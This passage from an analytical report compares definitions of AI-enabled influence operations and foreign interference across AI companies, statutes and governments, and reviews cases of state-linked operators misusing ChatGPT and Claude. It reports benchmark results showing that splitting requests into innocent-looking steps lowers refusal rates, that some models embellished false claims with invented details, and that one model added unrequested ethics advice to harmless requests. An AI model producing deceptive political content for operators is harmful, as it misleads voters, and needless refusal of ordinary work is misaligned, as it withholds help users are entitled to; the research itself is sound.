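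The Republican committee's advertisement with a computer-generated Talarico could be classified differently under these definitions. The committee put its name on the video, so it used no false identity in Meta's sense, and OpenAI could hardly call the advertisement covert. Anthropic's definition might include it, because fabricated content is enough if the purpose is to manipulate opinion.

Some researchers still define the term by the actor. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) uses "information operations" for deliberate, organised efforts by one state to shape public opinion and the flow of information in another. This definition matches the first three elements of subversion fairly well, although the two states needn't be rivals. It doesn't require a hostile aim or concealment, so an openly state-owned broadcaster can take part.

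| Source of definition | Who can run an operation | Whose opinions or decisions | Must it deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2009 | The US government | Foreign audiences | No |
| Weedon and colleagues | Governments and organised non-state actors | Anyone's | Not necessarily, but it must "distort" |
| Yadav and colleagues | Anyone | Anyone's | No |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Anyone | Anyone's | It must be covert or deceptive |
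| OpenAI | Anyone | Anyone's | Yes |
| Anthropic | Anyone | Anyone's | Yes, or use fabricated content |
| Meta | Anyone | Anyone's | Yes, through false identities |
| Quelle and colleagues | A state | People in another state | No |

### Why deception suits a company

Companies can see how accounts behave, but they can rarely see a sponsor's orders or motives. Weedon and colleagues built Facebook's approach around this limit in 2017. They looked for fake accounts by their behaviour, without assessing what the accounts posted, so Facebook also did not have to judge political opinions.

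OpenAI's August 2026 report shows the limits of what a company can establish. OpenAI banned accounts that very likely originated in Russia for promoting a bogus research institute, but said it could not determine how the operators were related to several real people in Israel who may have represented the institute. The operators had told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian, which was enough evidence of deception. If OpenAI's rule had required a state sponsor and a hostile aim, the company would have had to guess whether the accounts met those conditions or leave them active.

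A rule about deception also covers domestic operators. The University of Southern California's election security site (USC, 2021) quoted Facebook's finding that locals had run about half of the influence operations the company had removed since 2017, including some in the United States, Britain, Brazil and India. A company that looked only for subversion would have had no category for most of these local operations.

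The disadvantage is that a government can't tell from a label such as "coordinated inauthentic behavior" which state, if any, to hold responsible. Rules against false identities also don't cover open propaganda, so a state broadcaster can use its own name to spread the same story as a network of fake accounts.

### What users may do with the models

AI companies also need rules for people who ask a model to write political material, most of whom are not running an influence operation. Anthropic used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) says this ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, and replaces it with narrower restrictions from September 2025. Users may not deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or use Claude for voter and campaign targeting. For example, a candidate can now ask Claude to write an honest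 leaflet, but not to invent voters who recommend it.

Anthropic tests whether its models follow these rules. In April 2026 it reported results for 600 single prompts about elections, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, the figures fell to 94 and 90 percent. These lower scores matter more, because a competent operator would divide the work into innocent-looking steps.

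Anthropic also tested whether a model could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. With the safeguards removed, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, of the models tested, completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. Anthropic's definition of an influence operation concerns fake personas and fabricated content, regardless of who produces them, so it also applies when software does most of the work.

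### Is persuasion itself a dangerous capability?

A model could be very good at changing people's minds even if nobody uses it deceptively, and developers disagree about whether to treat this ability as a severe risk. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, tracked four: cybersecurity, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, model autonomy, and persuasion. OpenAI graded each from low to critical.

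The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the list to three areas and left out persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its terms of service, restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor for violations after release. OpenAI began treating persuasion as a form of misuse rather than something to measure before releasing a model.

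The new selection criteria help explain the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five: a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably does badly on the last criterion, because public opinion usually shifts gradually and people can change their minds again. But an election result is much harder to reverse, so the criteria may not fit political persuasion well. Monitoring after release also works only while an operator stays on the company's own service.

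By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Some experimental evidence supports taking this risk seriously. Quelle and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Canfer Akbulut and others, which found that models prompted to manipulate could change people's beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health.

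Neither approach to persuasion would have done much about the Talarico video, because its makers relied on a stolen identity and a false accusation, which didn't require a persuasive chatbot.

Researchers who catalogue AI risks have separated these problems more clearly. A widely used catalogue by Peter Slattery and colleagues has a category called "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". It covers more than influence operations and would also include a government's use of AI to watch its own citizens. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the catalogue's 24 categories (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The disinformation, surveillance and influence category was among the top three concerns for the next five years for 22.1 percent of them, behind only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent) and the centralisation of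 power (23.5 percent).

The catalogue has a separate category for AI systems that spread false information inadvertently, which would include Gemini's repetition of the claim about Talarico. It lists the ability to persuade and manipulate under a third category, "dangerous capabilities", along with weapons development and deception. One election could easily involve all three categories, so a survey result for any one of them doesn't measure how worried experts are about AI in politics overall.

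### What InfoOps Bench measures

InfoOps Bench tests whether AI models will write social media posts that promote claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. Quelle and colleagues collect about a million articles and posts a week from these sources, and software extracts the claims that would do harm if many people believed them. Each week they sample 50 claims and prompt every model with each claim in four ways, from a plain request for a post to a role-play as a news influencer or a campaigner.

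A second AI model then judges whether the tested model refused, kept the claim as it was, made it milder, or made it worse by inventing details or sources. A model's *integrity score* is the share of answers in which it refuses or makes the claim milder. The judge agreed with human reviewers 92.3 percent of the time on this main measure.

In July 2026, Quelle and colleagues reported results for 17 models from eight companies. Scores ranged from 9.3 percent for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Model size did not explain the range. The three Ministral models made the claim worse in more than 60 percent of their answers, and one added a line about turning deadly pathogens into weapons that was not in the original. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol kept the claim intact in 44.5 percent of its answers but never made one worse. The plain request succeeded most often,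 so an operator wouldn't need an elaborate prompt.

A model can also get a high score by avoiding politics. Quelle and colleagues checked for this with 50 harmless claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a satisfactory post for only 70 percent of them, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. GPT-5.4 Mini, an older OpenAI model, complied with 96 percent of the harmless requests and 34 percent of the state-linked ones, so it distinguished better between the two.

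Another 50 claims were factual but critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18 percent of these, compared with 96 percent of the harmless ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied with 24 percent, compared with 88 percent of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 had the best integrity score of any model from outside Anthropic, at about 75 percent, but its lower compliance on claims critical of China suggests that political censorship accounts for some of that score.

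Quelle and colleagues used only English prompts, and they expect that models would comply more often in other languages. They tested whether models would write the posts and did not measure whether anyone would believe them.

Their test also fits poorly with their definition, which requires a state sponsor. None of the prompts identifies the source of a claim or the person asking, because a real operator wouldn't disclose either. A Russian propagandist and a sincere voter in Ohio could type the same request, and the model would have to give both the same answer. It can refuse to write claims that look false or harmful, but it can't tell from such a request whether it is helping a foreign state.

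## How do laws and governments classify AI-generated persuasion and synthetic content?

Two kinds of government rule could apply to something like the Talarico video. The first depends on who acted and how, such as a foreign state hiding behind a false identity. The second depends on the technique or content, such as an unlabelled deepfake, no matter who made it. AI companies rarely know who is behind a request, so they can usually follow only the second kind. Prosecutors, intelligence agencies and diplomats mostly rely on the first, and those outside the United States usually call the conduct it covers "foreign interference".

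### American terms

The U.S. Code's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* section defines foreign malign influence as a hostile effort to influence American policy or public opinion "through overt or covert means". The definition applies only if a covered foreign government carries out, directs or substantially supports the effort. The covered countries are Russia, Iran, North Korea, China and any other that the centre's director adds.

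This definition requires a foreign state and hostility, though Congress didn't say what makes an effort hostile. It doesn't require concealment or harm, so Adet's signed letters would qualify if France were a covered country. On this point the statute is as broad as Kastner and Wohlforth's 2021 essay. The breadth does little damage because the section only governs what analysts study and report, and violating it carries no prison sentence.

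The Foreign Malign Influence Center itself used another definition in its election primer, *Foreign Malign Influence (FMI) and Elections* (2024), which describes "subversive, undeclared, coercive, and criminal activities" and includes non-state actors. An American agency has therefore already used "subversive" officially, but as one of four adjectives and without explaining it. The primer calls AI an "accelerant" of influence campaigns but does not include it in the definition.

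American intelligence agencies also distinguish election influence from election interference, but they have defined the terms in two ways. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) defines *election influence* as overt and covert efforts by foreign governments or their agents to affect an election. *Election interference* is the subset of those efforts that targets technical aspects such as registering voters or counting ballots. The 2024 primer instead treats interference as separate from influence and defines it as efforts to degrade or disrupt the country's ability to hold an election. The Talarico video is influence under both definitions, which explains Jim Himes's choice of words in October.

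The lesser-known U.S. legal term *active measures* is closer to subversion. The U.S. Code's *Notification of an active measures campaign* requires the intelligence chief to warn congressional leaders about foreign campaigns over nuclear weapons or missile defence. The next section defines active measures as activities intended to influence a person or government, in coordination with a foreign state's leaders or security services, where the state hides or does not acknowledge its role. Congress's examples range from front groups and forgeries to assassinations and terrorist acts, which roughly match Kastner and Wohlforth's second and third levels. The definition doesn't mention rivalry or hostility, so a friendly government's secret lobbying could also fit.

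### Foreign interference as a crime

To convict someone of foreign interference under the UK Parliament's *National Security Act 2023* (2023), a prosecutor has to prove three elements. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

- *Prohibited conduct.* Somebody committed another offence, coerced a person or made a misrepresentation. Lying about one's identity counts, and so does presenting true information in a misleading way.
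- *A foreign link.* The accused acted for a foreign power or intended to benefit one.
- *An interference effect.* The accused intended a certain effect, or was reckless about causing it. Examples are interfering with how someone takes part in an election and prejudicing the country's safety or interests.

The UK Act requires a much weaker foreign link than state sponsorship. An intention to benefit a foreign power is enough, and the prosecutor doesn't have to say which power. The Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation, the lawyer who monitors the Act, explained in his lecture *The Foreign Hand and Foreign Interference* (2024) that this helps with proof because foreign states go to great lengths to hide their role. If somebody made a video like the Texas one about a British candidate, the stolen identity would be a misrepresentation, and a prosecutor could succeed without proving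 that Moscow ordered the video.

The same provision also covers people whom few would call hostile. The reviewer's example is someone who campaigns to keep arms flowing to Ukraine, intending to benefit its government. That person stays within the law by campaigning openly and honestly, but using partial statistics or a fake account could count as misrepresentation. He therefore called the line between such campaigning and the crime "potentially wafer-thin". The government said journalists can take legal advice about where the line lies, but the reviewer doubted that many could afford it.

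He also explained that a Russian embassy openly campaigning on social media during local elections would not break the law, but the offence is meant to cover a hack backed by a foreign power, even if it reveals the truth about a candidate. He was less sure about disinformation that aims only to damage trust or sow division. Ministers wanted to include it, and "prejudicing the safety or interests" of the country seems wide enough to cover it, but he planned to keep under review whether the law can or should deal with such operations. Kastner and Wohlforth's concept clearly includes them, though British courts may struggle with them.

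Since July 2026, British law has also included a power that depends on who the actor is. The UK government's *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a power to designate bodies engaged in state threat activity, much as ministers already ban terrorist groups. The bill became law on 8 July, and Defence Online (2026) reported that it lets the Home Secretary designate foreign state organisations and state-linked groups. Under the new offences, supporting or assisting a designated body can be a crime even if the supporter deceives nobody.

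Australia passed its foreign interference offences in 2018, and *The Weight of a Word* (Ross, 2025) describes them as the first of their kind in the country's history. They apply to people who act for, or together with, a "foreign principal", a category that includes governments, international organisations and terrorist organisations. Under the general offence, as set out in a Parliament of Australia committee report on the bill, the accused must intend to influence a political process, or be reckless about doing so, and part of the conduct must be covert or deceptive or involve serious threats. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove harm to Australia.

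A second offence covers anyone who tries to influence a particular person without disclosing the foreign connection. It carries up to 20 years in prison, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Intentional Foreign Interference by Influencing a Targeted Person*. Australian Lawyers for Human Rights objected that this could criminalise "kindly and benign" influence. The Law Council of Australia worried about reporters who work covertly with a foreign source and asked for a public-interest defence. The Attorney-General's Department replied that conduct in the public interest was unlikely to be an offence, but this would do little to reassure a reporter already under police investigation.

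The Australian government's public explanation of foreign interference is narrower than the offence. The Department of Home Affairs' *Countering foreign interference* describes covert, deceptive or threatening activities for a foreign power "that harm Australia's interests", and contrasts them with open and lawful influence. New Zealand put a similar harm condition into its legislation. Its Parliament's *Crimes (Countering Foreign Interference) Amendment Bill* (2025) requires proof that the accused intentionally compromised a protected national interest, or was reckless about whether the conduct was likely to do so.

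One Australian conviction shows that foreign interference need not involve propaganda. Di Sanh Duong arranged a large donation to a hospital in the constituency of Alan Tudge, a federal minister whom he saw as a possible future prime minister. Duong had been in covert contact with Chinese intelligence officials, and in December 2023 he was found guilty of preparing an act of foreign interference. Tudge knew nothing of the scheme. It involved no false message and hardly any audience, so it would fall outside most AI companies' definitions of an influence operation. The British reviewer wondered whether juries would accept such an indirect link between a gift and any damage to a country's politics.

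### France and the European Union

French officials use a definition written for the internet. *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations*, by VIGINUM, the agency that detects foreign digital interference, quotes it from the 2021 decree that governs the agency. An operation must meet four criteria to fit the definition.

- A foreign state or a foreign non-state entity is directly or indirectly involved.
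- The factual claims are manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
- The spread is deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated.
- The claims are likely to harm the nation's fundamental interests.

Nicolas Roche, the senior official in charge of VIGINUM, told a parliamentary committee in March 2026 that the last two criteria matter most. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026), he said VIGINUM studies an operation's infrastructure more than its content and is not a "ministry of truth". Facebook took a similar approach in 2017.

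The definition includes actors whom Kastner and Wohlforth would leave out. Roche mentioned non-state groups from the American MAGA movement and operations that provoke arguments only to earn advertising revenue. But the definition excludes leaks of genuine emails that are presented fairly, which British law covers, because they would fail the second criterion.

Roche worried more about foreign actors manipulating AI models than about deepfakes, which he thought were not especially hard to detect. A definition that requires claims to spread through an online public communication service fits mass posting better than it fits an attempt to change what a chatbot tells one user in private.

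The European Union uses the term *foreign information manipulation and interference* (FIMI). The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, introduced the term in 2021 and defines it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could threaten values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. States, non-state actors and their proxies can carry it out.

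FIMI therefore doesn't require a state's involvement or a hostile aim, and the potential for harm is enough. It doesn't strictly require concealment either, although hiding the sponsor is a common form of manipulation. The service uses the term to describe and expose conduct, most of which is legal, so the definition can be looser than one a court applies. On the evidence investigators had within a day or two, the Talarico video would have counted as FIMI if its target had been in Europe.

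France is now drafting a rule that depends less on foreign origin. According to LCP's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), the interior minister presented a bill against foreign interference on 22 July, ahead of next year's presidential election. One provision would let a judge order online services to stop the massive, artificial spread of plainly false claims at any time of year, if the claims threaten certain national interests. The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026), an opinion from the body that advises the government on draft laws, notes that foreign origin is not an essential criterion in the text. It proposes replacing "foreign interference" in the bill's title with "protection of democratic life", and warns that even a fast judge might act too late because false stories spread quickly.

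### Rules about the technique or the content

The EU's AI Act applies to political deception whether or not foreigners are involved. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, or with that effect. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It fits a chatbot that pressures a vulnerable user better than it fits a fake video. A regulator using it against the makers of such a video would have to show that the deception was likely to change decisions and that a changed vote is a significant harm.

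The Act also requires disclosure. Companies that provide generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the audience. A similar duty covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties took effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a July law amending the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to add the marks. The Omnibus also postponed the stricter duties for "high-risk" AI to December 2027. This category includes systems meant to influence how people vote.

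A labelling rule would affect the two synthetic videos about Talarico differently. The Republican committee's advertisement already carried a label, so the main question would be whether it was clear enough. Storm-1516 would ignore the rule, because a label would defeat the purpose of a fake witness. Labelling rules therefore do more to regulate campaigns that intend to obey the law than to stop covert foreign operators, though machine-readable marks may help platforms find fakes made with mainstream tools.

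The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists *harmful manipulation* among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The other three are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation covers models that could help anyone, including a foreign ministry, a domestic party or a company, strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess for European regulators a risk similar to the persuasion risk that it dropped from its own framework.

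American rules on election deepfakes are patchier. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* reports that in 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write binding rules on AI in campaign material and clarified only that an existing ban on misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. That ban concerns candidates and their agents, so it doesn't apply to foreign states or the private firms that run AI personas for them. The Justice Department has used sanctions, money-laundering and foreign-agent laws against foreign operators case by case.

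Some states go further. Since 2019, Texas has made it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The Talarico video appeared two weeks before election day, but the law covers only videos that appear to show a real person doing something that never happened, and the man on screen did not have the former pupil's face. A prosecutor could argue that the clip still appeared to show the former pupil because it used his name, but would first need a defendant the state could bring to court.

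State laws also face constitutional limits. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes as a violation of free speech. The Regulatory Review reports that in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Because American courts strongly protect domestic political speech, lawmakers have a practical reason to keep "foreign" in a definition even when a domestic fake would do the same damage.

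### Is deceiving voters coercion?

International law prohibits states from intervening in one another's affairs, but it defines intervention narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the act must use coercion and concern something each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The Court found that the United States had broken this rule by training, arming and financing the Contras. It counted even the funding as intervention, though it did not consider funding alone a use of force.

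In this body of law, "subversive" has a more violent meaning than Kastner and Wohlforth give it. In a 1970 declaration on friendly relations, the UN General Assembly said that no state may organise, finance or tolerate subversive, terrorist or armed activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another state's regime. That description covers the Contras but plainly not the Talarico video. The declaration also condemns all forms of interference against a state's political elements, but the Court later treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention.

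Whether lying to voters can be coercive is disputed. The British reviewer cites an article by the legal scholar Steven Wheatley that raises the question of whether misrepresentation is coercive because, like violence, it damages free and informed choice. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) follows philosophers who distinguish coercion from manipulation. Coercion limits someone's options with a threat, while manipulation shapes their decision without their awareness, often by deception. On that view, Texans who saw the video were manipulated but not coerced, since they could still vote for either man. The British Act also lists coercion and misrepresentation separately.

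Whether a fake video breaks the rule of non-intervention depends largely on whether the voter or the state has to be coerced. A fake video almost never coerces a voter. But the rule protects states, and a state can lose control of its political choices without anyone threatening a voter. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said that a cyber operation that manipulated another country's election results would clearly violate the rule. Hackers could do this by secretly altering the count, without threatening anyone.

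Deception could in principle reach the same point. A campaign that sent thousands of people to the polls on the wrong day would take away their votes almost as surely as altering the count. A false accusation leaves voters much freer if the supposed accuser denies it within a day. Current law probably doesn't prohibit the Talarico video as intervention, even if Russian intelligence ordered it.

Other branches of international law don't fill the gap. The Vienna Convention bars diplomats from interfering in the host state's internal affairs, which would cover Adet's letters today but not an anonymous operator abroad. According to *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues, 2021), the only propaganda that human rights law explicitly bans is propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. A government that banned all propaganda would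 violate freedom of expression.

### A third candidate

"Foreign interference" already covers much of what "subversion" would add to "influence operation". It implies a foreign connection and a focus on a country's political life. It usually requires concealment, deception, coercion or corruption, so it excludes honest embassy campaigns. It also covers secret payments and threats that never reach an audience. It lacks two parts of the five-element test, a rival state as target and a hostile aim, and most legal versions also relax the requirement for a state sponsor.

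Leaving these out makes cases easier to prove but loses some information. Kahler, in *Foreign Influence and Democratic Governance*, proposes identifying malign influence by its means, whoever uses them, and then distinguishes adversaries who want to increase distrust from friendly governments that want favours. One of his examples is the scandal over cash given to members of the European Parliament for votes on issues of interest to Qatar and Morocco. This was corrupt foreign interference, but nothing suggests that either country wanted to weaken the EU. The term "interference" covers both this case and a Russian attempt to discredit an election, whereas "subversion" would cover only the Russian attempt.

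A government could keep the broad legal category and call a case subversion once it had evidence of a hostile aim. That would suit investigators, who usually establish the deception long before the motive. It would also avoid judging the same conduct differently depending on whether an ally or a rival is responsible, which Kahler sees as a problem.

"Foreign" is also hard to apply. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues note that green parties in different countries coordinate their campaigns without attracting much suspicion, whereas many people saw the Communist International as a front for Moscow. Kahler adds that domestic politicians may repeat a foreign government's arguments because they agree with them. "Subversion" has the same problems, since it also requires a foreign sponsor. "Interference" has a further drawback for American readers, because their intelligence agencies use it in a narrower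 sense.

| Rule or definition | Must a foreign state be involved? | Is concealment required? | Is a hostile aim required? | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign malign influence (statute) | Yes | No | Yes, but "hostile" is undefined | No |
| US active measures | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US election influence (2021) | Yes, or its agents | No | No | No |
| US election interference (2021) | Yes, or its agents | No | No | No, but it must target the voting process |
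| UK foreign interference offence | No, intending to benefit one is enough | No, coercion or another crime also counts | No | No, an intended or risked effect is enough |
| Australian general offence | No, other foreign principals count | Covert or deceptive conduct, or serious threats | No | No |
| French foreign digital interference | No, foreign non-state entities count | Not as such, but the spread must be artificial or automated | No | Likely harm to fundamental interests |
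| EU FIMI | No | Not as such, but conduct must be manipulative | No | Potential harm is enough |
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | No | No, but the technique must be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | No | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| EU AI Act, deepfake disclosure | No | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice, harmful manipulation | No | No | No | A risk of large-scale harm |
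| Texas deepfake law | No | Intent to deceive | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | No |
| International ban on intervention | Yes | No | No, but coercion is required | No |

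## Which covert foreign operations using AI count as subversion?

Often only the people who ordered an operation know its aim, but AI companies can now see part of it because operators type plans, drafts and even staff reports into chatbots. A social media company usually discovers a campaign after the posts have gone up. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an AI company may catch one while the operators are still choosing targets, but it can't see what happens after publication.

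The published cases can't show how common subversion is, because the companies choose which ones to publish and Anthropic describes its own as notable and novel rather than typical. But they contain enough detail to check each one against the five elements of Kastner and Wohlforth's concept of subversion: a state sponsor, a rival state as target, action inside that rival's domestic politics, a hostile aim, and concealment.

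### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The user wanted to post hostile comments about Takaichi, accuse her of far-right leanings, and email Japanese politicians, posing as foreign residents, to complain about her views on immigration. The plan also called for stirring up anger over the cost of living, using American tariffs to distract from relations with China, and spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

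ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which the operators had apparently run without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the report that means roughly "right-wing symbiont" and found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, alongside cartoons mocking Takaichi. One Pixiv user had labelled four of five cartoons as AI-generated, though they apparently didn't come from OpenAI's models.

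OpenAI linked the ChatGPT account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others, numbers OpenAI could not verify. But a rare hashtag appears both in a private report and in public posts, which is good evidence that the user knew the campaign from the inside. The hashtag is weaker evidence about who approved the campaign. The test doesn't require an order from Beijing, since a provincial police force is also part of the state.

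The evidence of aim is unusually direct because the operator wrote it down. Takaichi was about to lead the government, so there is little difference between punishing her for a remark and weakening Japan. In November, accounts using a slightly corrected version of the hashtag also attacked her over foreign policy, after she suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan. Few people saw any of these posts, but Kastner and Wohlforth's definition depends on intent. The campaign meets all five elements, though some doubt remains about the sponsor.

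Most of the same user's work had other targets. The reports described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and operators who posed as American immigration officials to frighten a critic who apparently lived in the United States. These operations target individuals rather than a rival state. OpenAI includes them under "covert IO" (influence operations), although threatening one person does little to sway public opinion. Anthropic uses "transnational repression" for some comparable Chinese cases, and that term describes these operations better than either "subversion" or "influence operation".

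### American data centres and a Chinese contractor

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that likely originated in China and tried to enter American debates about technology. OpenAI called them "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs".

The operators of the first group asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for English comments and images about data centres driving up household electricity bills. They wanted comic strips about the prices a power grid operator pays for generating capacity, based on reporting in a real regional newspaper. Accounts posing as Americans then posted the results on X with links to real news stories. Concealment is clear because the accounts misrepresented who was speaking, whether or not the message was true.

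OpenAI judged that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a large market for such companies grew after a 2016 directive made Chinese government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to "public opinion incidents". Even authorities in minor cities now want contractors to watch Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts, because an incident can start abroad. A provincial client may therefore buy this service mainly to protect officials' careers at home.

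That motive explains the fake accounts better than it explains comics about an American electricity auction. OpenAI thinks the operators were testing messages opposing AI infrastructure, in ways that would help Beijing gain an advantage over the United States. The same ChatGPT users drafted messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to talk about American policy failures. This suggests they were interested in damaging the country's reputation on subjects other than data centres.

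But a work report that the operators uploaded to ChatGPT described more ordinary objectives, including building credible, long-lasting accounts and reaching a larger audience. Complaints about electricity bills would suit those objectives, because many Americans already make them. OpenAI is also an interested party, since it depends on data centres and was a target in the "Tech and Tariffs" case. It is reasonable to read the operation as hostile to American policy, but the published evidence doesn't rule out a contractor building up accounts for later use. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was unfamiliar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears" (*OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*, 2026).

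The aim is clearer in the "Tech and Tariffs" case, but the sponsor is less clear. The users wanted cartoons that attacked American tariffs and showed only Donald Trump, not Xi Jinping. One user told ChatGPT to write material that would benefit China and called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for, if any. A linked set of X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI compares these attacks on its reputation with fake accounts that attacked the mining company Lynas in 2022 over a planned rare-earths plant in Texas. Damaging a company's reputation doesn't in itself intervene in a country's politics, though it could be part of a campaign against American technology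 policy.

### Praising Russia and attacking its rivals

ChatGPT users in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a bogus research body that published a "sovereignty index" flattering Russia. Its website, registered in February 2025, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to its listed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for social media posts advertising the site.

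A state that secretly improves its own image deceives people, but it doesn't necessarily try to weaken anyone. If a German reader comes away from the index thinking better of Russia and no worse of the government in Berlin, the image promotion has worked, but it is subversion only if the sponsor also wanted that reader's opinion to weaken Germany or change its policy.

Some of the Burke operators' work looks more hostile. The site's reports on France and Germany were polemics against their governments and elites. One operator also tried to change policy by writing German posts for the Telegram channel Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the European Union and the German government and called for better relations with Russia. The Takaichi plan was similarly mixed, with five attacks and one piece of image promotion about Inner Mongolia. The later status report kept the attacks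 and left out Inner Mongolia, which makes it fairly clear that the attacks were the operators' priority.

The Burke Institute case is, for now, a proven influence operation but only a possible case of subversion, because its sponsor has not been identified. The operators wrote in Russian, and one repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what a dozen Telegram channels were doing. Somebody may have been reading those summaries, but OpenAI named no state agency. Brandt, a former director of the American government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI makes attribution harder, partly because it removes the language mistakes that used to give foreign operators away. Brandt also reports that the institute issued an unsigned statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

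### Clear sponsors without a rival state

An operation can be firmly attributed and still not count as subversion. Of the political operations Anthropic exposed in September 2026, two of the most firmly attributed fail the test for subversion because of their targets.

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write scripts and posts for a local radio station, along with contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. The user also tracked opposition politicians and forged government documents. Anthropic linked the user to an influence organisation that it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in 2023, and called the operation state-directed. This was covert foreign interference by almost any definition, but it was not subversion of a rival. Most of the content supported the Central African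 government, which is Russia's partner, and attacked France, but the broadcasts did not try to intervene in French politics.

The other case concerned the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The aim was written in a file of standing instructions, which described an operation "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation, and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither should mention the UAE. Anthropic linked this work to UAE officials with high confidence. The evidence for the sponsor, hostility and concealment is strong, but the target, the Muslim Brotherhood, is a transnational movement and not a state.

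Anthropic linked one operation against Iran to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group that wants to replace the Iranian government. The operators had an AI agent study some 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then impersonate him in political conversations with his contacts. They also sorted people inside Iran by city, political views and arrest history. These methods resemble traditional subversion more than most fake social media posts do. But Kastner's definition requires a state to be behind the operation, and Anthropic identified none.

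Iran's own operations are harder to classify because the state sponsor is clear, but action inside a rival's politics is only partly established. Anthropic traced three accounts to people working in or for named Iranian propaganda institutions, who had hidden their locations but kept mentioning their employers. Their plans described a "soft war" over opinion at home and abroad, and one user wrote that cultural attachés should be the "director" of a story rather than its narrator. In one campaign, they attributed false claims to American research institutions, including RAND. But Anthropic saw much of the material circulating on Iranian platforms such as Eitaa, where the audience is mainly domestic.

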